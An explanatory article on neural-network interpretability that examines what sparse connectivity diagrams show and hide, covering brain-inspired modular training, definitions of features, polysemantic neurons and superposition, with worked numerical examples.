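# Neurons as nodes in neural network wiring diagrams, and the features those diagrams hide

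## Neurons, weights and features: what a network diagram draws

A connectivity diagram shows an artificial neural network with one node for each neuron and one line for each weight. The network is a computer program in which simple units called neurons transform input numbers into output numbers. Each weight controls how strongly one neuron affects the next. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Because the weights aren't chosen by hand, no one knows beforehand how the finished network will arrive at its answers.

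A drawing of an ordinary trained network is a solid mesh of lines. If most of the weights are zero or close to it, few lines are visible, and a reader can trace a path from input to output. The reader may then label each node with a word ("curve", "opening quote") and treat the drawing as an account of the computation. Safety researchers care whether that reading is sound because papers such as *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) have proposed these diagrams as a way to see what a trained network has learned.

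### One neuron in numbers

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. In symbols, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and activation function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron has inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 1, its weighted inputs are 1.5 and −2, which add up to −0.5. The bias raises the total to 0.5, and ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the activation is 0.5. With a bias of 0, the total would stay at −0.5 and the activation would be 0. A connectivity diagram looks the same for both versions, with two lines running into one node, one for a positive weight and one for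 a negative.

Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs, and the layers between the network's input and its output are called hidden layers. The weights between two layers form a matrix, a rectangular table with one entry for every possible line between their neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard neuron block of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the list of incoming numbers. A connectivity diagram draws the entries of W₁ and W₂ but usually omits the biases b₁ and b₂ and the function σ. For example, an illustration in Wolfram's *deep learning methods* shows two inputs feeding four hidden neurons through eight arrows. The biases, one per neuron, appear only in the text, so the picture shows eight of the layer's twelve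 trained numbers.

### What goes on the page and what stays off it

Liu, Gan and Tegmark developed brain-inspired modular training, a method that penalises long connections while the network learns, and they explain how they draw the resulting networks. A line's colour shows the sign of the weight, blue for positive and red for negative. Its thickness shows the weight's size relative to the largest weight in the same layer. The thickest line in every layer therefore looks the same whether its weight is 5 or 0.5, so readers can compare thicknesses within a layer but not between layers. The graphs include every weight, but they look sparse because the lines for tiny weights are too thin to see.

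Their own results show how much a bias can change a neuron's output. One of their networks, which they write out in full as a formula, sorts points in a plane into two interlocking crescents. One of its hidden neurons computes σ(1.44x₂ + 1.43), where x₂ is a point's vertical coordinate and σ is SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, defined as σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The line in the diagram represents only the weight, 1.44, and not the bias, 1.43. For a point at x₂ = −0.5, the weighted input is −0.72. Adding the bias raises it to 0.71, which gives an activation of about 0.48. Without the bias, the activation would be about −0.24.

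Diagrams usually omit inputs and activations too, but for a different reason. Weights stay fixed once training ends, so one drawing works for every input, but activations change with the input. If the ReLU neuron above receives the inputs 1 and 2 instead of 3 and 2, its total becomes −0.5 and its activation 0. For that input, it contributes nothing to the neurons it connects to, however thick the connecting lines are.

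Each of these omissions can be avoided. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers in which, at the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They extract a circuit, a subset of nodes and edges that they propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Their diagram of the circuit that closes a quotation in Python code has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It prints weights and biases as numbers and shows sample activations on a few hand-picked inputs. They use "node" more broadly than most, to cover single neurons, channels inside the attention mechanism (which moves information between words), and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream (the running list of numbers that all layers share). They define an edge as a nonzero entry in a weight matrix, so a missing edge means a weight of zero, whereas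 a line too thin to see stands for a small but nonzero weight.

Neural network diagrams have no agreed symbols, unlike circuit diagrams in electronics, so readers cannot use a shared notation to settle such differences. Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021), in *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams*, sampled 114 papers from conferences held between 2016 and 2018 and coded the 40 network diagrams they found. No two used the same set of graphic devices, 42.5% included an example input, and none followed an existing formal diagram language. Most of the diagrams show whole systems and their layers, so the percentages do not apply to neuron-level drawings.

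### Three uses of the word "feature"

The word that a reader writes beside a node names a feature, and researchers use that term for at least three things.

In the simplest sense, a feature is a property of the input, such as a photograph containing a curve or a sentence being inside quotation marks. The input has that property whether or not any network detects it. It is hard to say which properties should count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and aren't confident in any of them. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes, say, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network has found and chemists have not. They lean towards the third definition, that a feature is a property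 to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but concede that it is slightly circular. It also assumes that each feature would ideally have its own neuron, even if real networks are too small for that.

In the geometric sense, a feature is a direction in activation space. The activations of n neurons are n numbers, which fix a point in an n-dimensional space, and a direction specifies how much each neuron contributes. Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) across two neurons. When it is present with strength 5, the activations are 3 and 4, and computing 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 recovers the strength. A feature represented by the first neuron alone has the direction (1, 0). *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses separate names for the pattern in the input, the direction that encodes it (the feature vector) and its strength on a given input (the feature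 activation). In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature more broadly as a subspace, meaning a set of one or more directions, and treat whether it means anything as a separate question for experiment.

In the causal sense, a feature is a variable that the network uses to produce its output. Researchers test for such a feature by changing part of the network's internal state. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example with two sums, 17 + 25 and 30 + 47. The experimenter runs the network on 17 + 25 but copies in part of its internal state from the run on 30 + 47, then checks whether the answer changes as a step-by-step account of addition predicts. If the copied part holds the carried digit, the answer should drop from 42 to 32, because 7 + 5 carries a one and 0 + 7 does not. A drop to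 32 is evidence that the network uses that part as its carry.

Something can count as a feature in one of these uses but not in another. For example, a neuron's activation might follow some property of the input perfectly while its outgoing weights are all zero. A direction then encodes the property, but the output would be the same without it. A milder version of this problem arises whenever researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. A successful probe doesn't show how the network uses the information to produce its output, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. Barez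 and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to change the relevant behaviour when someone manipulates it. A similar definition, and the one that suits the question of diagrams, is that a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, whether in one neuron or across several.

### Polysemantic, distributed, superposed

A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Suppose neuron A has activation 1 for a cat, 1 for a car and 2 for both, while neuron B has activation 1 whenever there is a car and 0 otherwise. Neuron A is polysemantic, so its activation of 1 could mean either a cat or a car. The two activations together distinguish these cases, because A minus B is 1 exactly when there is a cat.

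A distributed representation spreads one feature over several neurons. Suppose neuron C outputs the number of degrees above freezing, or zero if it is colder, and neuron D outputs the number of degrees below freezing, or zero if it is warmer. At 3 °C the activations are 3 and 0, and at −2 °C they are 0 and 2. The temperature is C minus D. Neither neuron alone is enough to determine it. C, for example, is zero at every temperature below freezing. Liu and colleagues found a similar case in a small transformer trained to infer the slope of a line from an example. Several neurons correlated with the slope but none determined it, while certain pairs of neurons encoded it jointly.

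A set of neurons is in superposition when together they represent more features than there are neurons, using overlapping patterns of activation. Elhage and colleagues define this using a matrix W whose columns are the features' directions. The representation is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, which is always true when there are more features than neurons. Three features in two neurons must therefore overlap, so when one is active, it introduces error into readings of the others. Networks can keep this error, called interference, tolerable when features are rarely active together.

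Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, though people often treat it as proof. If three features share two neurons, at least one neuron has to take part in more than one feature. Neurons A and B, however, hold only two features, cat with direction (1, 0) and car with direction (1, 1). The matrix of these directions has an inverse, so there is no superposition, yet A is polysemantic because both features activate it. Car is also distributed, since it activates both neurons. Barez and colleagues make the same point about real networks, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish.

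### From the picture to the computation

With these terms in place, one can write out the reasoning that leads from a sparse diagram to a claim about what the network does:

1. Each node in the diagram is one neuron.
2. Each neuron has one meaning.
3. When a neuron has few edges, that meaning is clear.
4. The edges show which neurons influence which.
5. Therefore the picture shows what the network computes.

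Using nodes to represent neurons is largely a drawing convention, which a legend can explain, but the idea that each neuron has one meaning is a claim about trained networks. One reason to find it plausible is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from arbitrary mixtures of them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and argue that it encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. No such function acts on the residual stream. One could rotate its axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a network with identical outputs, so a label on a single channel there is less justified than a label on a neuron.

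Gao and colleagues also argue that neurons with few edges should have clearer meanings, because a neuron that can read from and write to only a few channels has little scope to spread a concept across many. This argument can conflate two benefits that Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) separate in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works. Sparse weights make the relations between neurons much simpler to analyse, but they may or may not make any single neuron easier to interpret.

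A weight sets how much one neuron adds to another's total, but the activation function determines what the receiving neuron outputs. In the worked ReLU neuron, with inputs 1 and 2, raising the first input from 1 to 1.5 moves the total from −0.5 to −0.25 and leaves the activation at 0. The edge has a weight of 0.5 but makes no difference to the output on that input. This is why Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set out to describe the inputs on which a given weight matters.

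The people who make these diagrams also rely on other evidence. Liu and colleagues offer visual inspection as a complement to probes and interventions. In the crescent network, they set weights to zero one at a time to see how the boundary between the classes moved. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for how well people understand a circuit. They spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, removing unnecessary nodes by hand and altering activations to test their descriptions of the remaining nodes.

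## How training produces a sparse wiring diagram

In an ordinary network, the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their weights, changes neither the outputs nor the usual penalties on large weights, so training doesn't favor a tidy arrangement. In a brain, however, a long connection takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why brains are modular, with many connections inside a group of cells and few between groups, while artificial networks are much less so. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives artificial neurons positions and penalizes long connections. Other researchers had already evolved tiny networks with a penalty on connections. Liu and colleagues add the penalty to training by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts every weight in the direction that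 lowers the error.

### Positions, costs and swaps

Before training starts, each neuron gets a point in a plane. The neurons of one layer sit in a row, evenly spaced over a width A, and each row lies a height y\* above the one before. The network doesn't use these coordinates to compute its output. They only determine the length d of each connection, which is the horizontal distance between two neurons plus y\*. Training then minimises

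total loss = prediction loss + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ y\*|b|)

The first sum runs over all the weights w and the second over all the biases b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The preprint multiplies the horizontal distance by A, although the coordinates already include A; Liu and colleagues dropped the extra factor in the journal version of December 2023.) If A is 0, every connection has the same length, so only the size of the weight matters. This is L1 regularization, a common way to make weights sparse. If A is above 0, the penalty is a form of locality regularization.

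Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.8, with A = 2 and y\* = 0.1, the values that Liu and colleagues use for learning formulas. If the two neurons are 0.1 apart horizontally, the connection has length 0.2 and its penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If they are 1.5 apart, the length is 1.6 and the penalty is 1.28. At λ = 0.01, these penalties add 0.0016 and 0.0128 to the loss.

The penalty pushes the short connection's weight towards zero with a slope of λd = 0.002 and the long connection's weight with a slope of 0.016, whatever the weights' sizes. A weight stays away from zero only if shrinking it would raise the prediction loss at least as fast as it lowers the penalty. The long connection therefore has to be eight times as useful as the short one to survive. Most weights don't meet this condition and shrink to almost zero.

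Gradient descent can still get stuck with a long connection that the network needs. Replacing it with a short one would mean weakening one neuron's useful weights while building up the same weights on a neuron elsewhere, and the error could rise in between. The method therefore also swaps neurons. Every 200 steps, it ranks the neurons in each layer by the total absolute size of their incoming and outgoing weights. It then swaps each of the top few (6 in the formula experiments, 30 in most others) with whichever neuron in its layer reduces the total connection penalty most, if any swap reduces it. A swap that brings the two neurons in the example from 1.5 apart to 0.1 apart cuts the penalty on their connection from 1.28 to 0.16 without changing its weight of 0.8.

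Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately by training a small network to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four inputs. L1 regularization alone gave a fairly sparse network with no visible modules, while the full method gave two parallel modules. The researchers also set the smallest parameters to zero and measured how fast the error grew. The distance penalty did best on this test, both with and without swaps. On this problem, the swaps seem to have improved the drawing of the network more than they increased its sparsity.

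### A picture of what training minimised

A line's thickness shows its weight's size relative to the largest weight in the layer, so tiny weights produce lines too thin to see. A weight of 0.8 gets half the maximum thickness if the layer's largest weight is 1.6, and a tenth if the largest is 8.

In these diagrams, a line's length follows the distance between its neurons, and its thickness follows the size of its weight. The penalty Σ d|w| therefore roughly measures, layer by layer, how much ink the drawing takes. Training minimises this penalty directly, so the method itself partly guarantees a clean picture. The picture becomes informative once we know that the network still performs well and would continue to do so without the faint lines. The journal version gives averages over five random starting points for ordinary training, L1 regularization and the full method. It also gives a modularity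 score, which compares the weight of the connections inside groups with the weight expected if connections were random.

| Task | Performance: ordinary, L1, full method | Modularity: ordinary, L1, full method |
|---|---|---|
| Distance formula (loss) | 0.00012, 0.00018, 0.0013 | 0.145, 0.328, 0.392 |
| Addition modulo 59 (accuracy) | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.194, 0.435, 0.535 |
| Reorderings of four objects (accuracy) | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.129, 0.371, 0.634 |
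| Slope from an example, transformer (loss) | 0.000078, 0.000072, 0.00018 | 0.085, 0.083, 0.161 |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (accuracy) | 98.5%, 98.4%, 98.2% | 0.073, 0.099, 0.238 |

On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, the preprint reported 98.0% accuracy with the method and 98.5% without it. Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance across all their tasks as absent or modest. That is fair for the accuracies, but the loss on the distance formula rises about tenfold, although it remains small. The table also shows that L1 regularization supplies more than half of the gain in modularity on addition, so the tidy diagrams aren't due only to positions and swaps. On digits and in the transformer, positions and swaps supply most or all of the gain, but the final modularity scores there are much lower.

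### Formulas: what the eye can find

The clearest success is a network with two outputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. After training, its diagram splits into two separate halves, one connecting x₂ and x₄ to the first output and the other connecting x₁ and x₃ to the second. Readers can see from the diagram that the two calculations are independent, provided the faint lines are negligible.

The picture doesn't show that one half computes a cube. To find out how, Liu and colleagues wrote out the surviving weights and biases as an equation. The cube is the difference between the outputs of two chains of neurons, neither of which contains a neuron that one could label "cube". When the quantity to be cubed is 0, the chains contribute about −0.63 and +0.63, which cancel.

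Another network learned three outputs that share their parts: x₁², x₁² + x₂², and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². In one of its layers only three neurons remained active, and they correspond to the three squares. This is the best case for giving each node one meaning, but it stops one layer earlier. Liu and colleagues write a square as

x² ≈ 0.35σ[1.41σ(2.64x) + 1.99σ(−1.80x + 0.05)]

where σ is SiLU, the smooth relative of ReLU. The two inner neurons have activations of about 1.04 and −0.25 when x is 0.5, and about −0.28 and 0.69 when x is −0.5. One responds mainly to positive values and the other mainly to negative values. The neuron that combines them contributes roughly 0.25 both times, as a square should.

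In a third network, which learned the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), a late layer had a single active neuron. The diagram shows that everything passes through this neuron. Only a plot of its activation against the quantity under the square root showed that the two match closely.

The final diagram of the crescent-sorting network is correct, but it could lead a reader to think wrongly that the network can no longer identify class 2. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000 of training, hidden neurons connected to both output nodes, one for each class. By the end, the six useful hidden neurons connected only to the node for class 1. The network can still identify class 2 because a last step, missing from the diagram, compares the two outputs to produce the probabilities. If the score for class 2 stays fixed, the score for class 1 alone can decide the answer.

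### Where one node is too small a unit

Addition modulo 59 works like a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The network in this experiment stores each number as a list of 32 trainable values, called an embedding, and passes the lists for the two numbers being added through two hidden layers. After training, its diagram looks like a tree with three roots, each belonging to a separate module. The diagram shows how many modules there are but not what each one does. Liu and colleagues had to plot the embedding values to find that two of the modules arrange the 59 numbers in a circle and the third arranges them in a three-dimensional bow tie.

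A circle needs two neurons, one for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical. If the horizontal neuron has an activation of 0.5 on a circle of radius 1, the number could be at 60° or 300°. The vertical neuron distinguishes the two positions, because its activation is 0.87 at 60° and −0.87 at 300°. The feature is the position on the circle, so a label on either neuron alone would describe only one of its two coordinates. Earlier studies needed statistical processing to find such circles, but here they line up with individual neurons. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the penalty also applies to the embedding.

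Liu and colleagues removed one module at a time to test what each contributes. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module. Guessing would give about 1.7%, so the remaining two modules still carry useful information. Each module seems to narrow down the answer, and all three are needed to settle it. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to majority voting, but in a simple vote among three reliable voters, losing one would change little.

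In a similar experiment, the network had to work out the result of applying one reordering after another, using S₄, the 24 ways of reordering four objects. Nine embedding neurons stayed active. One of them, neuron 22, has a clear single meaning because it is positive for reorderings that take an even number of swaps and negative for those that take an odd number. The count of nine also looked significant, because these reorderings can be represented by 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries. Liu and colleagues present this in the main text as exact agreement with theory.

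In their appendix, they tried to convert the entries of such a matrix into the learned values with a linear formula. The best fit left an error of 0.56, on a scale where 0 is perfect, and 100 random starts gave the same result. The explanation suggested by counting the active nodes therefore failed in its simplest form. The network apparently uses something else, which they conjecture is a combination of several representations.

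The transformer that infers a line's slope from an example is the clearest exception to one meaning per node. The diagram made the active neurons easy to identify, but none of them determined the slope on its own, while pairs of them did (neurons 8 and 9, and neurons 11 and 19). The pairs encode the slope nonlinearly, so no fixed weighted sum would recover it. In a variant where the example's input could be close to zero, which makes the slope hard to calculate, another pair of neurons divided the plane of their activations into four regions with abrupt boundaries.

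For the network trained on digit images, Liu and colleagues arranged the neurons in three dimensions so that each layer kept the pixel grid. The diagram shows connections disappearing from the edges of the image, where the pixels are always blank, and mostly negative weights in the middle layer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network detects the absence of patterns, but they aren't sure why most of these weights are negative. They also found 38 first-layer patterns with large weights, which they describe as more than edge detectors, though they don't assign each one a meaning.

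### What the positions mean, and how stable they are

Each neuron contributes one term to a sum in each neuron of the next layer. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A neuron's place on the page therefore carries no information beyond what is already in the weights. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes these positions as arbitrary bookkeeping, unlike physical locations in a brain. In the digit network, the output nodes for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other, probably because the digits look alike. Their closeness reflects similar incoming weights, but the network would classify images the same way if the two nodes were at opposite ends of the layer.

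*KAN 2.0* (2024) demonstrates this by applying swaps to already trained networks, both ordinary ones and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a function for each connection instead of a single weight. On a task with separable parts, swapping made the modules easy to see in both kinds of network. On a second task, it worked only for the Kolmogorov–Arnold network. Swapping doesn't change what a network computes, so the same network can have both a messy diagram and a tidy one.

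The wiring also varies from one training run to the next. Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ to one set of starting weights for the modular addition task. The final graph differed considerably between the second hidden layer and the output, although the modules stayed in mostly the same places. With entirely different starting weights, the details varied more, but the number of modules was still usually odd, and groups of three neurons in one layer still often fed a single neuron in the next.

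Liu and colleagues suspect that training has many branching points where a tiny change leads to a different solution. In the journal version, they list this sensitivity as a limitation and say theoretical work is needed to tell superficial differences from fundamental ones. Until then, a statement about neuron 22 applies to only one training run. The recurring tree shape is better evidence about how networks solve the task.

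### A test with automated circuit discovery

Liu and colleagues hoped that visible modules would help other interpretability methods. Nainani (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using digit classifiers trained in five ways: with no penalty, with L1 regularization alone, with L1 plus the distance penalty, with L1 plus the swaps, and with the full method.

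To find neurons that detect closed loops, Nainani ran each network on an image of an 8 and an image of a 3, then copied one neuron's activation at a time from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3. Nainani included in the circuit the neurons that moved the output closest to the output for an 8, and used the same procedure with other pairs, such as 4 and 9, to look for neurons that detect straight lines. Nainani then measured how far the circuit's raw outputs were from those of the whole network.

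For loops, the average difference was 1.27 with the full method, 2.34 with L1 regularization alone and 8.94 without a penalty. For straight lines the figures were 1.33, 1.38 and 7.12, so the full method had no clear advantage over plain L1 regularization. The full method produced the sparsest circuits in both cases (about 98% sparse, against 96% and 86%), but the networks they came from were already sparser. The search was less than 3% faster than in the unpenalised network, but training with swaps needed almost one and a half times as much memory.

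These results support the modest claim that a penalised network yields smaller circuits that match it more closely. Scale may explain part of the gap between the penalised and unpenalised networks, because a penalty that shrinks weights can also shrink the outputs being compared. The test also doesn't establish what any neuron detects. A neuron that helps distinguish an 8 from a 3, for example, could be detecting the 8's closed loops or the extra ink on its left side. Nainani raises a deeper worry that squeezing a network into fewer neurons could leave all of them polysemantic, in which case a small circuit wouldn't be understandable.

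### Later and larger networks

Later researchers have mostly extended the idea to new kinds of small network. *Growing Brains* (2023) applies the penalty to recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applies a version of it to networks that have two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and choose moves in simple grid games. Instead of labelling individual neurons, the paper explains what each module does.

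An algorithm finds the modules from the weights and from correlations between activations, so nobody has to pick them out by eye. Soligo and colleagues then disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50. In one network this cut the number of up and down moves by 95%, which is good evidence that the module controls vertical movement. To remove the faint lines from the diagram, they also deleted weights smaller than 1% of the largest in their layer and trained the remaining network further. The resulting networks had lost about 90% or more of their parameters.

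When the penalty was strong enough for modules to appear, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in two games with moving obstacles, and by 0.8% in a game of finding a key. As the penalty grew, the networks in the obstacle games relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. A network with a cleaner diagram can therefore have learned a cruder strategy, and its diagram may be of little use for predicting what a network trained without the penalty would do.

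Soligo and colleagues also give an example of a diagram that is useful without neuron labels. A network that had learned the video game Pong kept strong connections to the input for the opponent's position. The opponent follows the ball, so the network could use the opponent's position instead of tracking the ball, and would then fail against an opponent who played differently. The researchers removed that input and retrained the network with only a small loss in performance.

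Work on larger language models shares the aim of brain-inspired modular training more than its method. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) cites that training but restricts how information moves between parts of the model instead of penalizing distance. At 29 million parameters, its recommended design raises the validation loss by 2.5%, and a stricter one raises it by 8%. *Topoformer* (2025) limits connections to nearby neurons in a model at the scale of BERT, an older language model from Google. Its layers develop an orderly spatial layout without a significant loss of performance. The layout maps where a layer responds, but it doesn't provide a diagram in which one can trace individual weights.

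In June 2026, Seet and colleagues still described the results of brain-inspired modular training as limited to small-scale tasks. The method is harder to apply to transformers because every layer that shares the residual stream has to use the same order of neurons, which restricts the swaps. Liu and colleagues also removed a standard transformer component called LayerNorm because it rescales activations in a way that works against sparsity. Large networks are also hard to draw, and Liu and colleagues consider connectivity graphs useful only for small ones. A layer that connects 4,096 neurons to 16,384 has 67 million weights, so even if only one in a thousand survived, the diagram would contain 67,000 lines.

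## How a sparsely connected neuron can carry several features

A neuron with few edges can still carry many features. The number it can carry without errors depends partly on how often the features occur in the data, which a drawing of the weights does not show.

### Weights, activations and features can each be sparse

The word "sparse" can describe three things. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, so a diagram has few edges. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one input. Feature sparsity means that each feature is present in few inputs. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define feature sparsity as the probability S that a feature is zero; otherwise, it is positive. They note that training cannot control S because it is a property of the data.

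A network can have one kind of sparsity without the others. A neuron connected to a single pixel has only one edge, but if that pixel is bright in half of all photographs, the neuron is active half the time and the feature is common. A rare word is a sparse feature even if thousands of densely connected neurons respond to it. A connectivity diagram shows weight sparsity, and sample activations, if included, hint at activation sparsity, but one has to look at the data to determine feature sparsity.

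Superposition depends on feature sparsity. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a small network to compress five features, some more important than others, into a hidden layer of two numbers and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

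An even smaller example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters how rare the features are. Two features are each independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). One hidden unit with no activation function stores the first minus the second. One output is the ReLU of this number, and the other is the ReLU of its negative. Both outputs are correct unless the two features are present together, in which case they cancel and both outputs are 0. This happens with probability p², which is once in 10,000 inputs if p is 0.01 but 81% of inputs if p is 0.9. The diagram has the same two lines in and two lines out in both cases.

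Without the ReLU, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove a more general version for a network with n hidden units whose outputs pass through a cubic function. If each feature is active with probability p, such a network can reduce its error by order pn without superposition, and by order pn³ with it, if there are more than n³ features and p is below about 1/n³. Superposition brings no such gain when the output is linear.

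The number of neurons a layer needs depends mostly on k, the number of features present at the same time. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) that, if one fixed linear readout must recover every combination of k features, this number grows almost as fast as k² but only logarithmically with the number of possible features. A layer can therefore represent a huge number of possible features if each input contains only a few of them.

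### Six features in four neurons

A small network with sparse wiring can carry more features than it has neurons. For example, four hidden neurons can carry six features, one for each pair of neurons. When feature {i,j} is present, it adds 1 to neurons i and j. The input layer uses 12 of its 24 possible edges, and each neuron has a fan-in of 3. For each feature, an output computes ReLU(hᵢ + hⱼ − 1), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of the feature's two neurons.

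| Features present | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | {1,2} | {1,3} | {1,4} | {2,3} | {2,4} | {3,4} | False outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,4} | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2,4} | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {3,4} | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
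| {1,2} and {3,4} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| {1,2} and {1,3} | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The network reads each feature correctly when it is alone, although each neuron responds to three features. When {1,2} and {3,4} are present together, all four neurons are active and the network also reports the four absent features. A better output layer wouldn't help, because the combinations {1,3} with {2,4} and {1,4} with {2,3} produce exactly the same activations. In the last row, two features share neuron 1. The network reports two absent features and gives the two that are present a strength of 2 instead of 1.

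The network therefore makes a mistake whenever two or more features are present. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, it makes a mistake in about 0.15% of them, and if each appears in 30%, it makes a mistake in 58%. The wiring, weights and biases are the same in both cases.

When some features are stronger than others, interference can also change their order of strength. Cui and colleagues give an example with three features of strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. One hidden unit stores the first, and another stores the second minus the third, so this layer has only three edges. The readout gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the weakest feature appear strongest.

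### Counting features by counting edges

With 100 neurons there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so the same scheme carries 4,950 features. Each feature connects to 2 of the 100 neurons, so the input layer uses 2% of its possible edges. Each neuron carries 99 features. An input with one feature activates only two neurons. The network therefore has both weight sparsity and activation sparsity, but every neuron is still highly polysemantic.

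In the larger network, two features that share no neuron still cause exactly four false outputs, but thousands of other outputs are correct. If k features are present and no two share a neuron, 2k neurons are active and 2k(k − 1) outputs are false, so five features cause 40 false outputs. Features must also be rarer in the larger network. If each of the 4,950 features appeared in 1% of inputs, about 50 would be present at once, and more than half of the absent features would have false outputs.

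To get a general formula, count the input edges in two ways. If there are n neurons with a fan-in of d, there are n·d edges. If there are F features and each connects to c neurons, there are F·c edges. The two counts must be equal, so

F = n·d/c

For the network of 100 neurons, this gives 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. The fraction of possible edges in use is c/n, which doesn't depend on d. A pair code on 2,000 neurons would use one in a thousand possible edges, about the density of the sparsest transformers that Gao and colleagues trained. Each neuron could still carry 1,999 features. The percentage of weights that are zero is therefore a poor guide to how many features a neuron carries.

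If every incoming edge carries a single feature, a neuron with a fan-in of d can serve at most d features. A fan-in of 1 therefore prevents features from sharing a neuron. If each feature is carried by c neurons, there can be more features than neurons only when d exceeds c. For example, 100 neurons with a fan-in of 4 can carry 200 features, with each feature carried by a pair of neurons and each neuron serving four features.

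Such a cap also reduces interference. With only 200 of the 4,950 pairs in use, most false outputs would fall on pairs that represent nothing. Two features that share no neuron now cause fewer than 0.1 false outputs on average, compared with four in the full pair code.

Another way to reduce interference is to give each feature more neurons. Nine neurons can carry 12 features if each feature uses three neurons and no two features share more than one. Each output adds up its three neurons and subtracts 2. Any two features can be present together without causing a false output, because together they contribute at most 2 to the total for a third. The formula again gives the count, 9 × 4 / 3 = 12. A pair code on nine neurons would carry 36 features but would fail as soon as two were present.

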